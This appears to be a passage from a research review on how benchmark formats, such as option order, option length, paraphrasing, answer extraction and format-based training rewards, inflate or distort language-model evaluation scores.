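By 2024, several groups had shown that reordering the options could change a model's accuracy, including Pezeshkpour and Hruschka in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to the Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*. For *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024), Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues shuffled MMLU's options twice and tested ten models. They counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in both the original and the shuffled order, and averaged the results over the two shuffles. The score of Llama 3 70B (the version trained to follow instructions) fell from 80.3% to 75.3%, and that of Gemma 7B from 51.7% to 38.0%.

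Because this measure requires a model to be right twice, no score can rise, and even a model with no position bias would lose marks. If a model reliably answers a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, its ordinary score is k + (1 − k)/4, and its score for being right twice is k + (1 − k)/16. Llama 3 70B's ordinary score of 80.3% implies that k is about 74%, which gives a second score of 75.4%, almost exactly the reported figure. For Gemma, the formula gives 39.6%. Falcon 40B has the largest shortfall, scoring 39.8% against an expected 43.4%. The loss of lucky guesses could therefore explain most of the fall in every model.

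Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, found that small changes to popular multiple-choice benchmarks moved models by up to eight places in the rankings. They changed the method of selecting an answer as well as the order of the options, so the scoring rule may explain some of the movement.

Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, measured position preferences more directly. They tested nine open models on MMLU-Pro and on AGIEval, a collection of questions from exams such as the SAT and LSAT. They put every right answer at A in one run, at B in the next, and so on. The models wrote out their answers, and a program extracted the letter. Depending on the model, accuracy varied by 4 to 14 points on MMLU-Pro. On AGIEval, it varied by 2 to 8 points for eight of the models, but Mistral Nemo 12B's ranged from 35.9% to 65.1%.

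The researchers also ran the tests five times in a fixed order, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, to see how much of the variation would have happened anyway. Llama 3.1 405B's MMLU-Pro score ranged from 70.5% to 75.3% when the positions of the right answers changed, but just from 72.6% to 72.9% when only the random seed changed. Its individual answers, however, changed about as often in both cases. Two runs with different orders agreed on 83.1% of the questions, and two runs with different seeds agreed on 83.3%. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence of order sensitivity unless researchers also know how often the answer changes when the order stays the same.

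### Finding a pattern in nonsense

*ABCD* shows that some models can score well on questions with no meaningful content. Its authors wrote 1,000 four-option questions out of random words, such as a string of unrelated nouns with "Arms" as the answer, and chose the right answers at random. As in many benchmarks, the prompt began with five solved examples. In each run, they put the right answer in the same position in every example and test question.

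Some of the 13 models had median scores above 95%, and all of them averaged at least 40%, compared with 25% for chance. GPT-OSS wrote in its reasoning that the earlier answers had all been in the same position. Others, such as Qwen3-8B, regularly scored above 50% without mentioning the pattern.

In the next test, identical dashes replaced the letters, models had to give the full text of their chosen answer, and a language model matched each reply to the nearest option. Median scores fell by 12.5 to 52 points, and several models came close to 25%, although some still reached about 50%.

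This skill depends only on format, so it would work in any subject. But it needs a pattern that ordinary benchmarks rarely contain. When the right answers are spread at random over the positions, five solved examples don't help a model predict the position of the sixth answer. The result shows that models will use a regularity in the format if there is one, but not that MMLU or GPQA has one.

On real tests, the dashes made accuracy steadier for most models, and across five benchmarks the variance between orders fell to about a third. On MMLU-Pro, however, the variance barely fell on average, and many models did best with the options in their original order under both methods. The authors see this as reliance on position, but it would also be expected if the models had seen the questions before or if the original order was easier to read. Gupta and colleagues found that more than 95% of MMLU's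 questions list their options in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3, which shuffling destroys.

### Newer models

Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, tested 18 models that accept both text and images, including the leading commercial ones of May 2026. They asked each question in six orders and counted it as unstable if the model chose at least two different answers. On MMLU-Pro and a test of common sense, 36% of the questions were unstable for the average model. The figure was 9% for ChatGPT 5.5, 11% for Gemini Pro 3.1 and 79% for the smallest Qwen model.

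The researchers also sent two Gemini models the identical question six times with the randomness setting at zero, and some answers still changed. They estimate that the order of the options accounted for 51 to 75% of the instability on MMLU-Pro, and the rest would probably have happened without any reordering.

The same project reordered other kinds of material and found that sensitivity to order is not limited to multiple choice. In one task, the model read several passages and wrote a short answer. Changing the order of the passages made 41% of the answers unstable, slightly more than reordering options did.

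*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) studies models built only to choose from a list, for instance to pick the next tool for an AI agent. When a question counted as right only if the model chose correctly in every order tried, ten such models lost between 13.5% and 64.2% of their average accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

The loss grew with the number of options. On one set of customer requests, OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with 4 options but only 44.2% with 151. Part of that growth comes from the measure, because the researchers tested as many orders as there were options. If each order had an independent 0.5% chance of turning a right answer into a wrong one, a model would keep 98% of its accuracy over 4 orders and 47% over 151.

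To remove the sensitivity to option order, they changed a small model so that it processes each option on a separate branch after the question. No option comes before any other, so their order can't affect the choice. After training, this version matched the average accuracy of an ordinary one. The branches also prevent the model from reading one option in light of another, so such comparisons seem to have added little to the ordinary version's score, at least in a model of this size.

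### Longer options and true-or-false questions

Changing the length of an option tests whether a model tends to pick longer answers, which could raise its scores. If right answers tend to be longer than wrong ones, because the examiner added a qualification to make them strictly correct, a model with this tendency will gain marks in every subject.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Generalization*, asked GPT-4o to lengthen answer options without giving hints. In a question about the capital of France, "Berlin" became "Berlin, known for its vibrant culture and historical landmarks". They then lengthened only the right option or only one wrong option. People checked 100 of the rewritten MMLU questions and found a problem in one.

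Lengthening the right option raised every model's score. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, went from 60.3% to 89.0% on MMLU. Lengthening a wrong option lowered every score.

| Model | MMLU, original | Fall with a longer wrong option | ARC-Challenge, original | Fall with a longer wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3 | 24.0 | 77.3 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.7 | 18.1 | 90.0 | 6.0 |
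| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5 | 11.9 | 78.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.4 | 9.8 | 95.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.8 | 8.2 | 91.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.5 | 5.9 | 91.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85.2 | 1.9 | 96.5 | 1.0 |

Zhao and colleagues also turned each question into two true-or-false statements, one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. A model had to judge both correctly, so random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time, the same as on a four-option question. GPT-4o's MMLU score fell from 84.7% to 59.5%, and only the smallest model's score fell more.

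Rewording a multiple-choice question as true-or-false statements removes the list of options, which reordering does not, but it also changes the task. In multiple choice, a model only needs to rate one option as more plausible than the rest. To label a statement true or false, it has to determine whether the statement is plausible enough, so a model that answers "true" too readily will get the false statement wrong even if it would have ranked the options correctly.

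### Rewording the question

The largest of these paraphrase experiments is reported in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took nearly 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, SciQ (school science) and RACE (reading comprehension from English exams). GPT-4o mini rewrote each question in five ways, leaving the options and their order unchanged. The researchers then tested 34 models by label scoring, with the options labelled by numbers instead of letters.

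On average, a model gave the same answer to all six versions of a question about 70 to 85% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

Among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.51. Several of the weakest had nearly identical scores of around 25% on every benchmark, as if they always chose the same number, in which case rewording the questions would hardly affect their answers.

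Lunardi and colleagues tested whether the original wording had an advantage by assembling 1,000 versions of each benchmark, picking one of the six wordings at random for each question. They compared each model's score on the original benchmark with the middle half of its 1,000 scores. On MMLU, 28 models scored above that range with the original wording, 5 scored within it, and 1 scored below it. If the original wording had no advantage, only about a quarter of the models should have scored above the range. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

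The count doesn't measure how far the scores fell. The 1,000 scores for a model lie close together because each is an average over thousands of questions. Suppose a fifth of 14,000 questions are so sensitive to wording that the model gets each one right half the time. The standard deviation of the score is then about 0.2 points, so a small fall would be enough to put the original score above the range.

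The models in the paper averaged 54% on both the first and the fifth rewording. On the original questions, they averaged about 59% if each benchmark counts equally and 55% if each question does. The typical fall is therefore roughly 1 to 5 points.

Rewording the questions barely changed the rankings. For each benchmark, the rankings by original and reworded scores had a Kendall correlation above 0.9, which means that fewer than 5% of the pairs of models swapped places. This stability is partly expected, because the models' averages ranged from 24% to 87%, and a fall of a few points can't reorder models that are 20 points apart. Still, it suggests that familiarity with the original wording isn't what separates strong models from weak ones.

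### Rewording questions that have no options

Scores fall similarly when questions without answer options are reworded. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models' free-text answers to reworded questions from two tests of facts (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two of mathematics (GSM8K and MATH-500). The researchers discarded rewordings that shared too many words with the original and used two automatic checks to remove those that had changed the meaning.

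Every model scored lower on GSM8K, by 3.3 to 6.4 points on average, and 11 of the 13 scored lower on MATH-500. Changes on the tests of facts were smaller and more mixed, though some models' scores could hardly fall on SimpleQA because they originally answered fewer than 5% of its questions correctly.

Individual answers changed much more than the averages did. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% with the original wording, and also 16.9% when the researchers scored each question by its most frequent result across all wordings. The two results differed for 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses happened to cancel.

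Because scores also fall on tests with written answers, the fall in the six-benchmark experiment can't be attributed to the tests being multiple choice.

### Other reasons for a joint fall

A model that has memorised a benchmark's questions may recognise them less easily when they are reworded. Since the best-known benchmarks have all been public for years, contamination could make many scores fall together on reworded questions, even if the benchmarks test no common skill. Lunardi and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause, because more models' scores fell on the older benchmarks. But the correlation with release date was only −0.33, which is not statistically significant with six benchmarks. They also found similar instability in the benchmarks' test questions and training questions. Developers are freer to train on the training questions, so one might expect a difference if memorisation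 were the main cause.

Flawed paraphrases would also lower every model's score. If a rewritten question leaves out a condition, knowing the subject won't lead a model to the expected answer. Lunardi and colleagues had not yet checked their rewordings by hand. Faghih and colleagues had people compare about 1,250 pairs of questions and found that both questions asked for exactly the same thing in 92 to 98% of pairs, depending on the test.

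The error rate of 2 to 8% is about the same size as the falls on GSM8K, so faulty rewordings could explain them. A model that gets 94% of the original questions right would lose 4.7 points if one rewording in twenty were unanswerable. GPT-4.1's results also fit this explanation. Its average on GSM8K fell by 4.3 points, but its score by the most frequent result fell by only 0.4, and a single bad rewording lowers the average over all the wordings without changing the most frequent result. However, Faghih and colleagues repeated the check with several stricter model judges, and their conclusions stayed the same.

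The scoring method is a third possible cause, and *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for it. The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The templates varied the instructions, the labels and the way of asking for a reply, but not the questions. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when the researchers scored it by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point when another model read Gemma's written replies and judged whether they were right.

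The rankings of the four open models also became more consistent across templates, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge. On MATH, it was already 0.96 with a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, so a careful program can do as well as a model judge.

Hua and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. Their evidence is good for changes of template, but some sensitivity remains. Even with the model judge, the same four models had a rank correlation of only 0.50 between templates on GPQA. When people read one model's replies on each benchmark, they found that 73% of the questions had the same result with all 12 templates. The other 27% changed for reasons other than the scorer. Hua and colleagues also didn't reword the questions. Faghih and colleagues graded written answers, where the scorer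 is less likely to reject a correct reply for its form, and still found that many results changed.

A rigid answer format can lower scores on several tests in a battery at once, even though the models know as much as before. In *SCORE*, one of the ten prompts required models to reply with only a single letter and to end with a set phrase, and every model scored unusually low with it on both MMLU-Pro and AGIEval. Mistral Large scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro with this prompt, against an average of 63.6% over all ten, and 61.5% on AGIEval, against an average of 68.8%. Nalbandyan and colleagues call the effect curious and leave the prompt out of their later analysis. Scores probably fell because the instruction discourages models from working through the question first.

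### Do the same models fall most on every test?

Scores could fall on every test under any of these explanations. Checking whether the models that lose the most on one test also lose the most on the others would better distinguish between them. Bad paraphrases would lower all models' scores by about the same proportion. If the tests all relied on a skill that only some models have, the models' losses would follow the same order on every test.

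None of the studies described here reports this comparison, but several publish results for each model, which is enough to calculate it. The table below compares how the models rank, from most to least affected, on each pair of tests.

| Change | Tests compared | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the right answer (range of scores) | MMLU-Pro and AGIEval | 9 | 0.86 |
| Reordering options or passages (unstable answers) | Multiple choice and short answers | 18 | 0.97 |
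| Lengthening a wrong option (fall) | MMLU and ARC-Challenge | 7 | 0.94 |
| Splitting into true-or-false statements (fall) | MMLU and ARC-Challenge | 7 | 0.81 |
| Rewording the question (fall) | GSM8K and MATH-500 | 13 | 0.16 |

The two high figures for order probably reflect general ability more than format. Weaker models answer with lower confidence, so any disturbance changes their answers more. Paruchuri and colleagues found a correlation of −0.95 between a model's ability and its instability. Their 0.97 also links a test that has options with one that doesn't, so skill at multiple choice can't explain it. For the nine models in *SCORE*, controlling for accuracy reduces the correlation of 0.86 to 0.7 with accuracy figures from AGIEval, or to 0.2 with figures from MMLU-Pro, but nine models are too few to settle how much of the correlation ability explains.

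The score drops from rewording show hardly any pattern. This may be because no common skill is involved, but the comparison is weak. The MATH-500 sample had only 152 questions, so each is worth about two-thirds of a percentage point, and the models' GSM8K scores fell by such similar amounts that the order of the drops could easily be due to chance.

The best evidence of a shared weakness comes from making a wrong option longer. Models that lose more points on one test tend to lose more on the other, and the correlation is still about 0.9 after allowing for accuracy on either test, so general ability doesn't explain the pattern. Qwen2.5 7B is more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B on both tests, yet it lost more on both. Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o had almost the same score on MMLU, but Qwen lost 9.8 points and GPT-4o lost 1.9. Contamination is also an unlikely cause, because the question and the right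 answer keep their original wording.

The preference also seems separate from a general sensitivity to changes. When Zhao and colleagues replaced names and objects in GSM8K problems, which have no options, all seven models did worse. But how far each model's score fell was unrelated to how far it fell with longer options on MMLU (rank correlation −0.08).

The experiment used a small sample of seven models from three developers and a small battery of two tests. GPT-4o wrote the longer options, and the two models least affected by them on MMLU were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which may be less easily swayed by text in their own style. The experiment also introduced the length differences itself, whereas on the original tests a preference for long answers raises scores only to the extent that the right options are longer than the wrong ones.

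## Do short-answer and templated tests reward a shared skill too?

A model taking a short-answer test can't eliminate options, try each one in a formula or pick the nearest. But the test still has rules about where the answer must appear and in what format. If many tests share these rules, a model that has learned to follow them can score higher on all those tests without solving more problems.

### How a program marks a short answer

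Many mathematics tests require the model to reason in writing and put its final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around the text between the braces. A program called an answer extractor finds the answer in the reply, often by looking for the last box. It tidies the answer, for instance by removing spaces, and compares it with the answer key. Some programs compare the characters, while others use algebra software that recognises equal expressions. If the extractor finds nothing, the reply counts as wrong.

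One question from MATH-500 asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3) in simplest radical form. The points are 6 units apart horizontally and 9 vertically, so the distance is √(36 + 81) = √117 = 3√13. The table shows how a program that reads only boxed answers would mark four possible replies.

| Final answer in the reply | Comparing characters | Using algebra software |
|---|---|---|
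| 3√13, in a box | Right | Right |
| 3√13, in an ordinary sentence | Wrong | Wrong |
| √117, in a box | Wrong | Right |
| 10.82, in a box | Wrong | Wrong |

The unboxed 3√13 is completely correct but gets no credit. Rejecting √117 is easier to defend, because the question asked for the simplest form.

Guessing is harder on short-answer tests than on multiple-choice ones, but it can sometimes work. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) examined 7,500 training problems from MATH and found that many have a small set of likely answers, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 10. Such problems made up 69.2% of the easiest group and 45.9% of the hardest.

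### How often extractors misread a reply

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared extractors with human readers. They let eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters write out their replies to multiple-choice questions. Four people then read 1,000 of the replies and recorded which option the model meant in each.

The usual extractor searches for set phrases such as "The answer is". When the prompt specified the answer's format, this method's agreement with the human readers was 0.98 out of 1, after correcting for chance. With prompts for step-by-step reasoning instead, agreement fell to 0.84.

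When replies used step-by-step reasoning, the extractor found no answer in 11.3% of those to science and mathematics questions and 5.3% of those to humanities questions. A model that learned to end with the expected phrase could score higher in both areas. The gain would be smaller than these percentages, since some of the missed answers are wrong anyway.

Requiring a set answer form makes replies easier to read, but it can make models worse at the task. On the science and mathematics questions, the models averaged 47.2% when they reasoned step by step and 43.6% when they had to answer in a set form. On the humanities questions, they averaged 55.0% either way. These scores come from a more flexible extractor, a language model trained to find the answer in a reply, so they mostly reflect the answers themselves.

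Flexible extractors can be too lenient. One model reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe, then gave "Africa" as its final answer. Human readers treated such replies as having no valid answer. Of 1,000 replies that contradicted themselves this way, the better of two flexible extractors recognised only 1.9% as invalid.

### One convention, many subjects

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) shows how the habit of boxing answers can raise scores on tests far from mathematics. The paper compares base models with versions that developers trained further by reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics problems. In this training, a program checks each answer and rewards the model if it is correct.

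On an ARC-Challenge question about a runner's average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained version put B in a box. Both answers are right, but an extractor that reads only boxes marks the base model wrong.

Lyu scored the same replies twice, once with extractors copied from public code and once with an extractor that accepts an answer in a box or in the text. For four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with the other one. The remaining 18.5 points, or 82% of the reported gain, came from where the models wrote their answers, and this share was between 81% and 84% on each test. When language models, rather than extractors, read a sample of the replies, the overall share was 77%.

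Training on mathematics raised the reported scores on multiple-choice tests in subjects such as law and history, mainly by getting models to put their answers in boxes. This formatting skill is unrelated to choosing between options, but the scoring rule rewards it, which gives the tests a shared weakness.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the extractor. On one set of ARC-Challenge replies, the gain was 30.6 points with two extractors that read only boxes and 1.0 point with one that also looks for letters in the text. With one that looks for a line beginning "Answer:", there was a loss of 1.8 points. Lyu applied the box-reading extractors to tests on which their developers don't use them, so the 82% is not an estimate for published results.

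The effect also nearly disappeared in a pair of models with 32 billion parameters, where format accounted for about 2% of the gain. The base model in that pair already boxed nearly every answer when asked. Models that reliably put answers where instructed have little to gain from learning the format, so comparisons with base models are the most vulnerable to this effect.

On MATH-500 and GSM8K, at least 96% of the replies with a readable answer contained a box, both before and after training, so extractors that read only boxes showed almost no format gain. But this percentage leaves out replies that never state an answer, and some base models produce many of those.

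### Rewarding the form of an answer

Researchers can also reward a model for the form of its answer, whether or not the answer is right. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with six models in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*. They rewarded one copy of each model for any final answer that was a properly written mathematical expression, and another copy only for correct answers. The table gives average accuracy on three competition-style tests (AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023).

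| Model | Before training | Reward for format | Reward for correct answers | Format gain as a share of the other gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (with extra mathematics training) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |
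| Mathstral 7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

The format reward raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B's accuracy from 16.7% to 26.7% on AIME 2024, from 50.8% to 72.6% on MATH-500 and from 42.2% to 55.4% on AMC 2023. The AIME result is the least certain because the test has only 30 problems, so a 10-point gain amounts to three problems.

The reward can change how a model works as well as how it presents the result, so we can't conclude that 91% of this model's improvement was better formatting. The same training raised its scores by about 10 points on each of two programming tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which run the model's code and don't require a boxed answer. Xin and colleagues think the training mostly brings out abilities the model already had.

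### Rewards that ignore the right answer

Even random rewards can raise scores. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used several kinds of reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Nothing in particular (half of all replies, at random) | 21.4 | 10.2 |
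| Anything in a box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

Better formatting can explain only part of these gains. Before training, the scorer could read 78.9% of the model's replies. If it marked the rest wrong, perfect formatting could add at most 21.1 points, so at least 8 of the 29.1 points gained by rewarding correct answers must have another cause.

Formatting probably contributes much less than that maximum. Of the replies the scorer could read, 62.6% were right. If the unreadable ones were right equally often, making them readable would add about 13 points, close to the gain from rewarding boxes. But the unreadable replies probably include many failed attempts, such as ones where the model kept repeating itself.

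When only the prompt was changed, with no training, accuracy didn't always rise with the share of replies the scorer could read. With one detailed prompt, the scorer could read 93.1% of the replies and the model scored 61.6%. With a paragraph of meaningless placeholder Latin added to the question, the scorer could read only 84.1% of them, but the model scored 68.8%.

The researchers trace much of the improvement to a habit of this model. In 65% of its replies, it wrote Python code in its reasoning, which it could not run. Those replies were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with the box, wrong-answer or random reward raised the share of replies containing code to about 90% or more. Simply making each reply begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points.

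When the box reward also required a reply without Python, accuracy stopped improving. This is evidence against boxes as the main cause, but the ban also took away the model's most successful method, and the resulting loss could have hidden a gain from better formatting.

Writing out code is a way of solving a problem, so it isn't a format skill. It is also specific to certain models. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse when trained with random and wrong-answer rewards.

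In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to a rule in the training algorithm that limits how much one update can change a word's probability. The limit is loosest for words the model already gives a high probability, so random rewards can strengthen its existing tendencies. Xin and colleagues set up their training to avoid this effect, so their format gains must have another cause.

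### Weak baselines and memorised problems

In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu objected that many such gains are measured against baselines that are too low. They examined seven reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. In most, the untrained model scored below its official results or those of a standardised evaluation. Quite a few trained models also scored below those results. Poor answer formats and extraction are likely causes, but so are text-generation settings and length limits. The essay compares published scores and doesn't retest the models.

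The prompt experiments in *Spurious Rewards* support part of the objection. With a prompt from another project, the untrained Qwen model scored 63.2%, the same score it reached after training with the box reward and the original prompt. Measured from 63.2%, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 points to 7.6, and the gain from correct answers falls from 29.1 to 15.3. The comparison is rough because the baseline and the trained models used different prompts, but Shao and colleagues found that training with either prompt led to similar final scores.

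A related problem is the chat template, the fixed layout that marks who is speaking in a conversation. Base models have not been trained on conversations in this layout. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen's base models did much worse on MATH-500 with the official chat template than without it, and concluded that much of the apparent gain from training came from adapting to the template. The same adaptation could raise a model's score on every test that uses the template.

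But Wu and colleagues consider contamination the main reason that random rewards worked. When they showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the figures were 0% and 2%. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, they were 3.8% and 2.4%.

Results on AIME 2025, which is newer than the models in *Spurious Rewards*, fit this explanation. The test has the same format as AIME 2024, but rewards not based on the correct answer changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, compared with a gain of about 10 on AIME 2024. A gain from formatting alone should carry over to new problems, though it might be small on this test because formatting can recover marks only on problems that the model solves, and it solved few of these.

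### New numbers in an old template

Researchers can guard against memorised answers by turning a problem into a template and filling it with new names and numbers. Suppose Mia buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 5, leaving 19. The template is "(name) buys *a* boxes of *b* pencils and gives away *c*", and the answer is *a* × *b* − *c*. A model that has only memorised "19" will fail when the numbers change.

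A model that has learned to multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third will get every version right. It might still fail if the story mentioned the 5 pencils first, or gave the number left and asked how many boxes Mia bought. Changing only the numbers therefore tests whether a model has memorised an item, but not whether its skill is limited to the template. Testing for that limit requires a different story or a different unknown, with equally difficult mathematics.

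The best-known early example is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which made templates from 100 GSM8K problems and filled each one 50 times. Most models did worse on the new versions, and the paper argued that they were matching patterns instead of reasoning. Critics replied that many of the differences could be due to chance. Each of the 50 tests had only 100 questions, so a model with a true accuracy of 90% would score between 84% and 96% on about 95% of them. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, which would lower scores even if the model had memorised nothing.

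Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered questions from common mathematics tests correctly when they changed the numbers. When they retold the questions with a different story, the model stopped using Python, the method behind much of its success. They show this with individual examples and don't measure the effect on accuracy.

Wu and colleagues built a more heavily templated test, RandomCalculation, from randomly generated arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. Every problem opens with the same instruction and requires the final value in a box. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and tested it on 300 others. The model improved steadily only with rewards based on the correct value. On five-step expressions, random and wrong-answer rewards sometimes produced small, unstable gains, which the researchers attribute to the model learning the format. These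 gains faded on ten-step expressions.

The model can't have memorised these expressions, so the steady improvement reflects something it learned in training. But the training and test problems all used the same template, so the experiment can't show whether the model also got better at arithmetic in word problems.

Agreement between a test and a varied copy has the same limitation. Wang and Heckel found that models ranked similarly on GSM8K and GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, but inconsistently on GSM8K and MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test. When every model first practised on each test, without seeing the answer key, the GSM8K and MathQA rankings agreed much better. The earlier agreement between GSM8K and GSM-Plus may therefore have come partly from familiarity with that kind of problem. But the practice used the tests' own questions, so it could have taught the models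 more than the format.

### One complete question, one checkable answer

Most short-answer and templated tests also use questions that contain all the information the model needs and have one answer that a program can check. On these questions, the model never has a good reason to ask for more information or refuse.

Suppose someone asks how long a 300-kilometre drive will take but doesn't give a speed. A careful model would ask for the speed or state the one it assumed. Another might silently assume 100 kilometres an hour and put "3 hours" in a box. If a test always gives the speed, both models can get full marks. The box reward in *Spurious Rewards* went further, giving nothing to a model that declined to answer and left out the box.

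This makes the test narrow, which is different from inflating its scores. A score is inflated if it overstates how well a model handles the test's content, as when a lenient extractor accepts a reply that contradicts itself. A score of 80% on complete problems can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how the model handles incomplete ones. Correcting the extractor would fix the inflated score, but the test would stay narrow until it included new kinds of questions.

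Because such tests are narrow, their average misleads people who treat it as a measure of general usefulness. A battery of mathematics, physics and economics problems can cover a lot of material without including a single problem that the model should question.

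## How much of the difference between models comes from format?

Researchers need tests in more than one format to tell how much of the difference between models comes from format rather than from general ability or knowledge of a subject.

### Crossing subjects with formats

Psychologists faced the same problem with questionnaires and ratings. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, in which researchers measure several traits with each of several methods and compare all the correlations. For language models, the traits could be subjects and the methods formats.

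The smallest version has two subjects and two formats. Researchers might give many models the same chemistry and law questions, once as multiple choice and once as free text. The table shows the correlations they would find in an invented example. As in the earlier illustration, each test's scores have a variance of 180, of which 100 comes from general ability and 16 from skill at the format. Another 36 now comes from knowledge of the subject, and the remaining 28 is specific to the test.

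| | Chemistry, multiple choice | Law, multiple choice | Chemistry, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, multiple choice | 0.64 | | |
| Chemistry, free text | 0.76 | 0.56 | |
| Law, free text | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

Two tests of the same subject in different formats share general ability and subject knowledge, so they correlate at 136/180, or 0.76. As before, tests of different subjects correlate at 0.64 in the same format and 0.56 in different formats. The difference between the same-format and different-format correlations is 16/180, or about 9%, which equals format skill's share of the variance in one test.

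If the variance in format skill were above 36, scores on tests with the same format would correlate more strongly than scores on tests of the same subject. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, the tests would then measure the subjects poorly.

Results from human exams suggest that format can account for only a small share of the differences in scores. Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1994) analysed the American Advanced Placement exams in computer science and chemistry, which combine multiple-choice questions with written problems. The written problems mostly measured the same proficiency as the multiple-choice questions, plus a small factor of their own. Format may matter more for models than for students, because one developer can train heavily on a format that another neglects.

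### Tables with missing cells

Nobody appears to have filled in such a table for a full battery of AI benchmarks. Sakhawat and colleagues proposed a multitrait-multimethod design for language models, but they explicitly exclude formal logic, arithmetic and code, which make up much of a typical battery. Desai and colleagues collected scores for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, but they could apply this kind of design only to parts of their data. They point out that existing benchmarks don't vary subject and format systematically.

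One of those parts was tests of social bias. Several benchmarks measure bias about both gender and race, and Desai and colleagues found that the gender and race tests from one benchmark ranked models more similarly than gender tests from two different benchmarks did. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and race bias as two separate traits, the two gender tests should have agreed more. However, the two halves of one benchmark share more than a format, including a definition of bias, and a model's biases about gender and race may be closely related.

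The other part tested reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests. The earlier finding that a shared scoring format predicts agreement better than a shared concept comes from these tests, with regression coefficients of 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When the researchers distinguished only between tests marked by a model judge and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer helped predict agreement.

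This comparison barely separates format from concept, because only the refusal tests use a model judge, and all but one of them do. The exception is a multiple-choice refusal test, whose rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of other refusal tests. A format effect would produce this pattern, but this is only one test.

Desai and colleagues may also have removed some of the strongest format effects before they began. They dropped four short-answer tests because the rankings seemed to depend on how well models followed the output format. For three models also tested in HELM, the average correlation with HELM's results was 0.25 on these four tests and 0.74 on ten others. HELM's prompts included solved examples, unlike theirs. The prompt for one of the four tests, bAbI, asked for a single-word reply, although 52 of the 1,000 items required a two-step route such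 as "west north". On those items, 47 of the models scored zero. Dropping such a test makes sense in a study of what benchmarks measure, but an ordinary battery might well include it.

Other researchers have tested the same subject in two formats. In *OmniVCBench* (2026), a cell biology benchmark, multiple-choice and open-response scores correlated at 0.94 across 11 models. The correlation was 0.96 among the seven open-weight models but 0.21 among the four proprietary ones. Four models are too few for a reliable correlation. Still, the overall correlation depends partly on the large difference between the two groups, so it is weaker evidence of whether the formats agree on models of similar ability.

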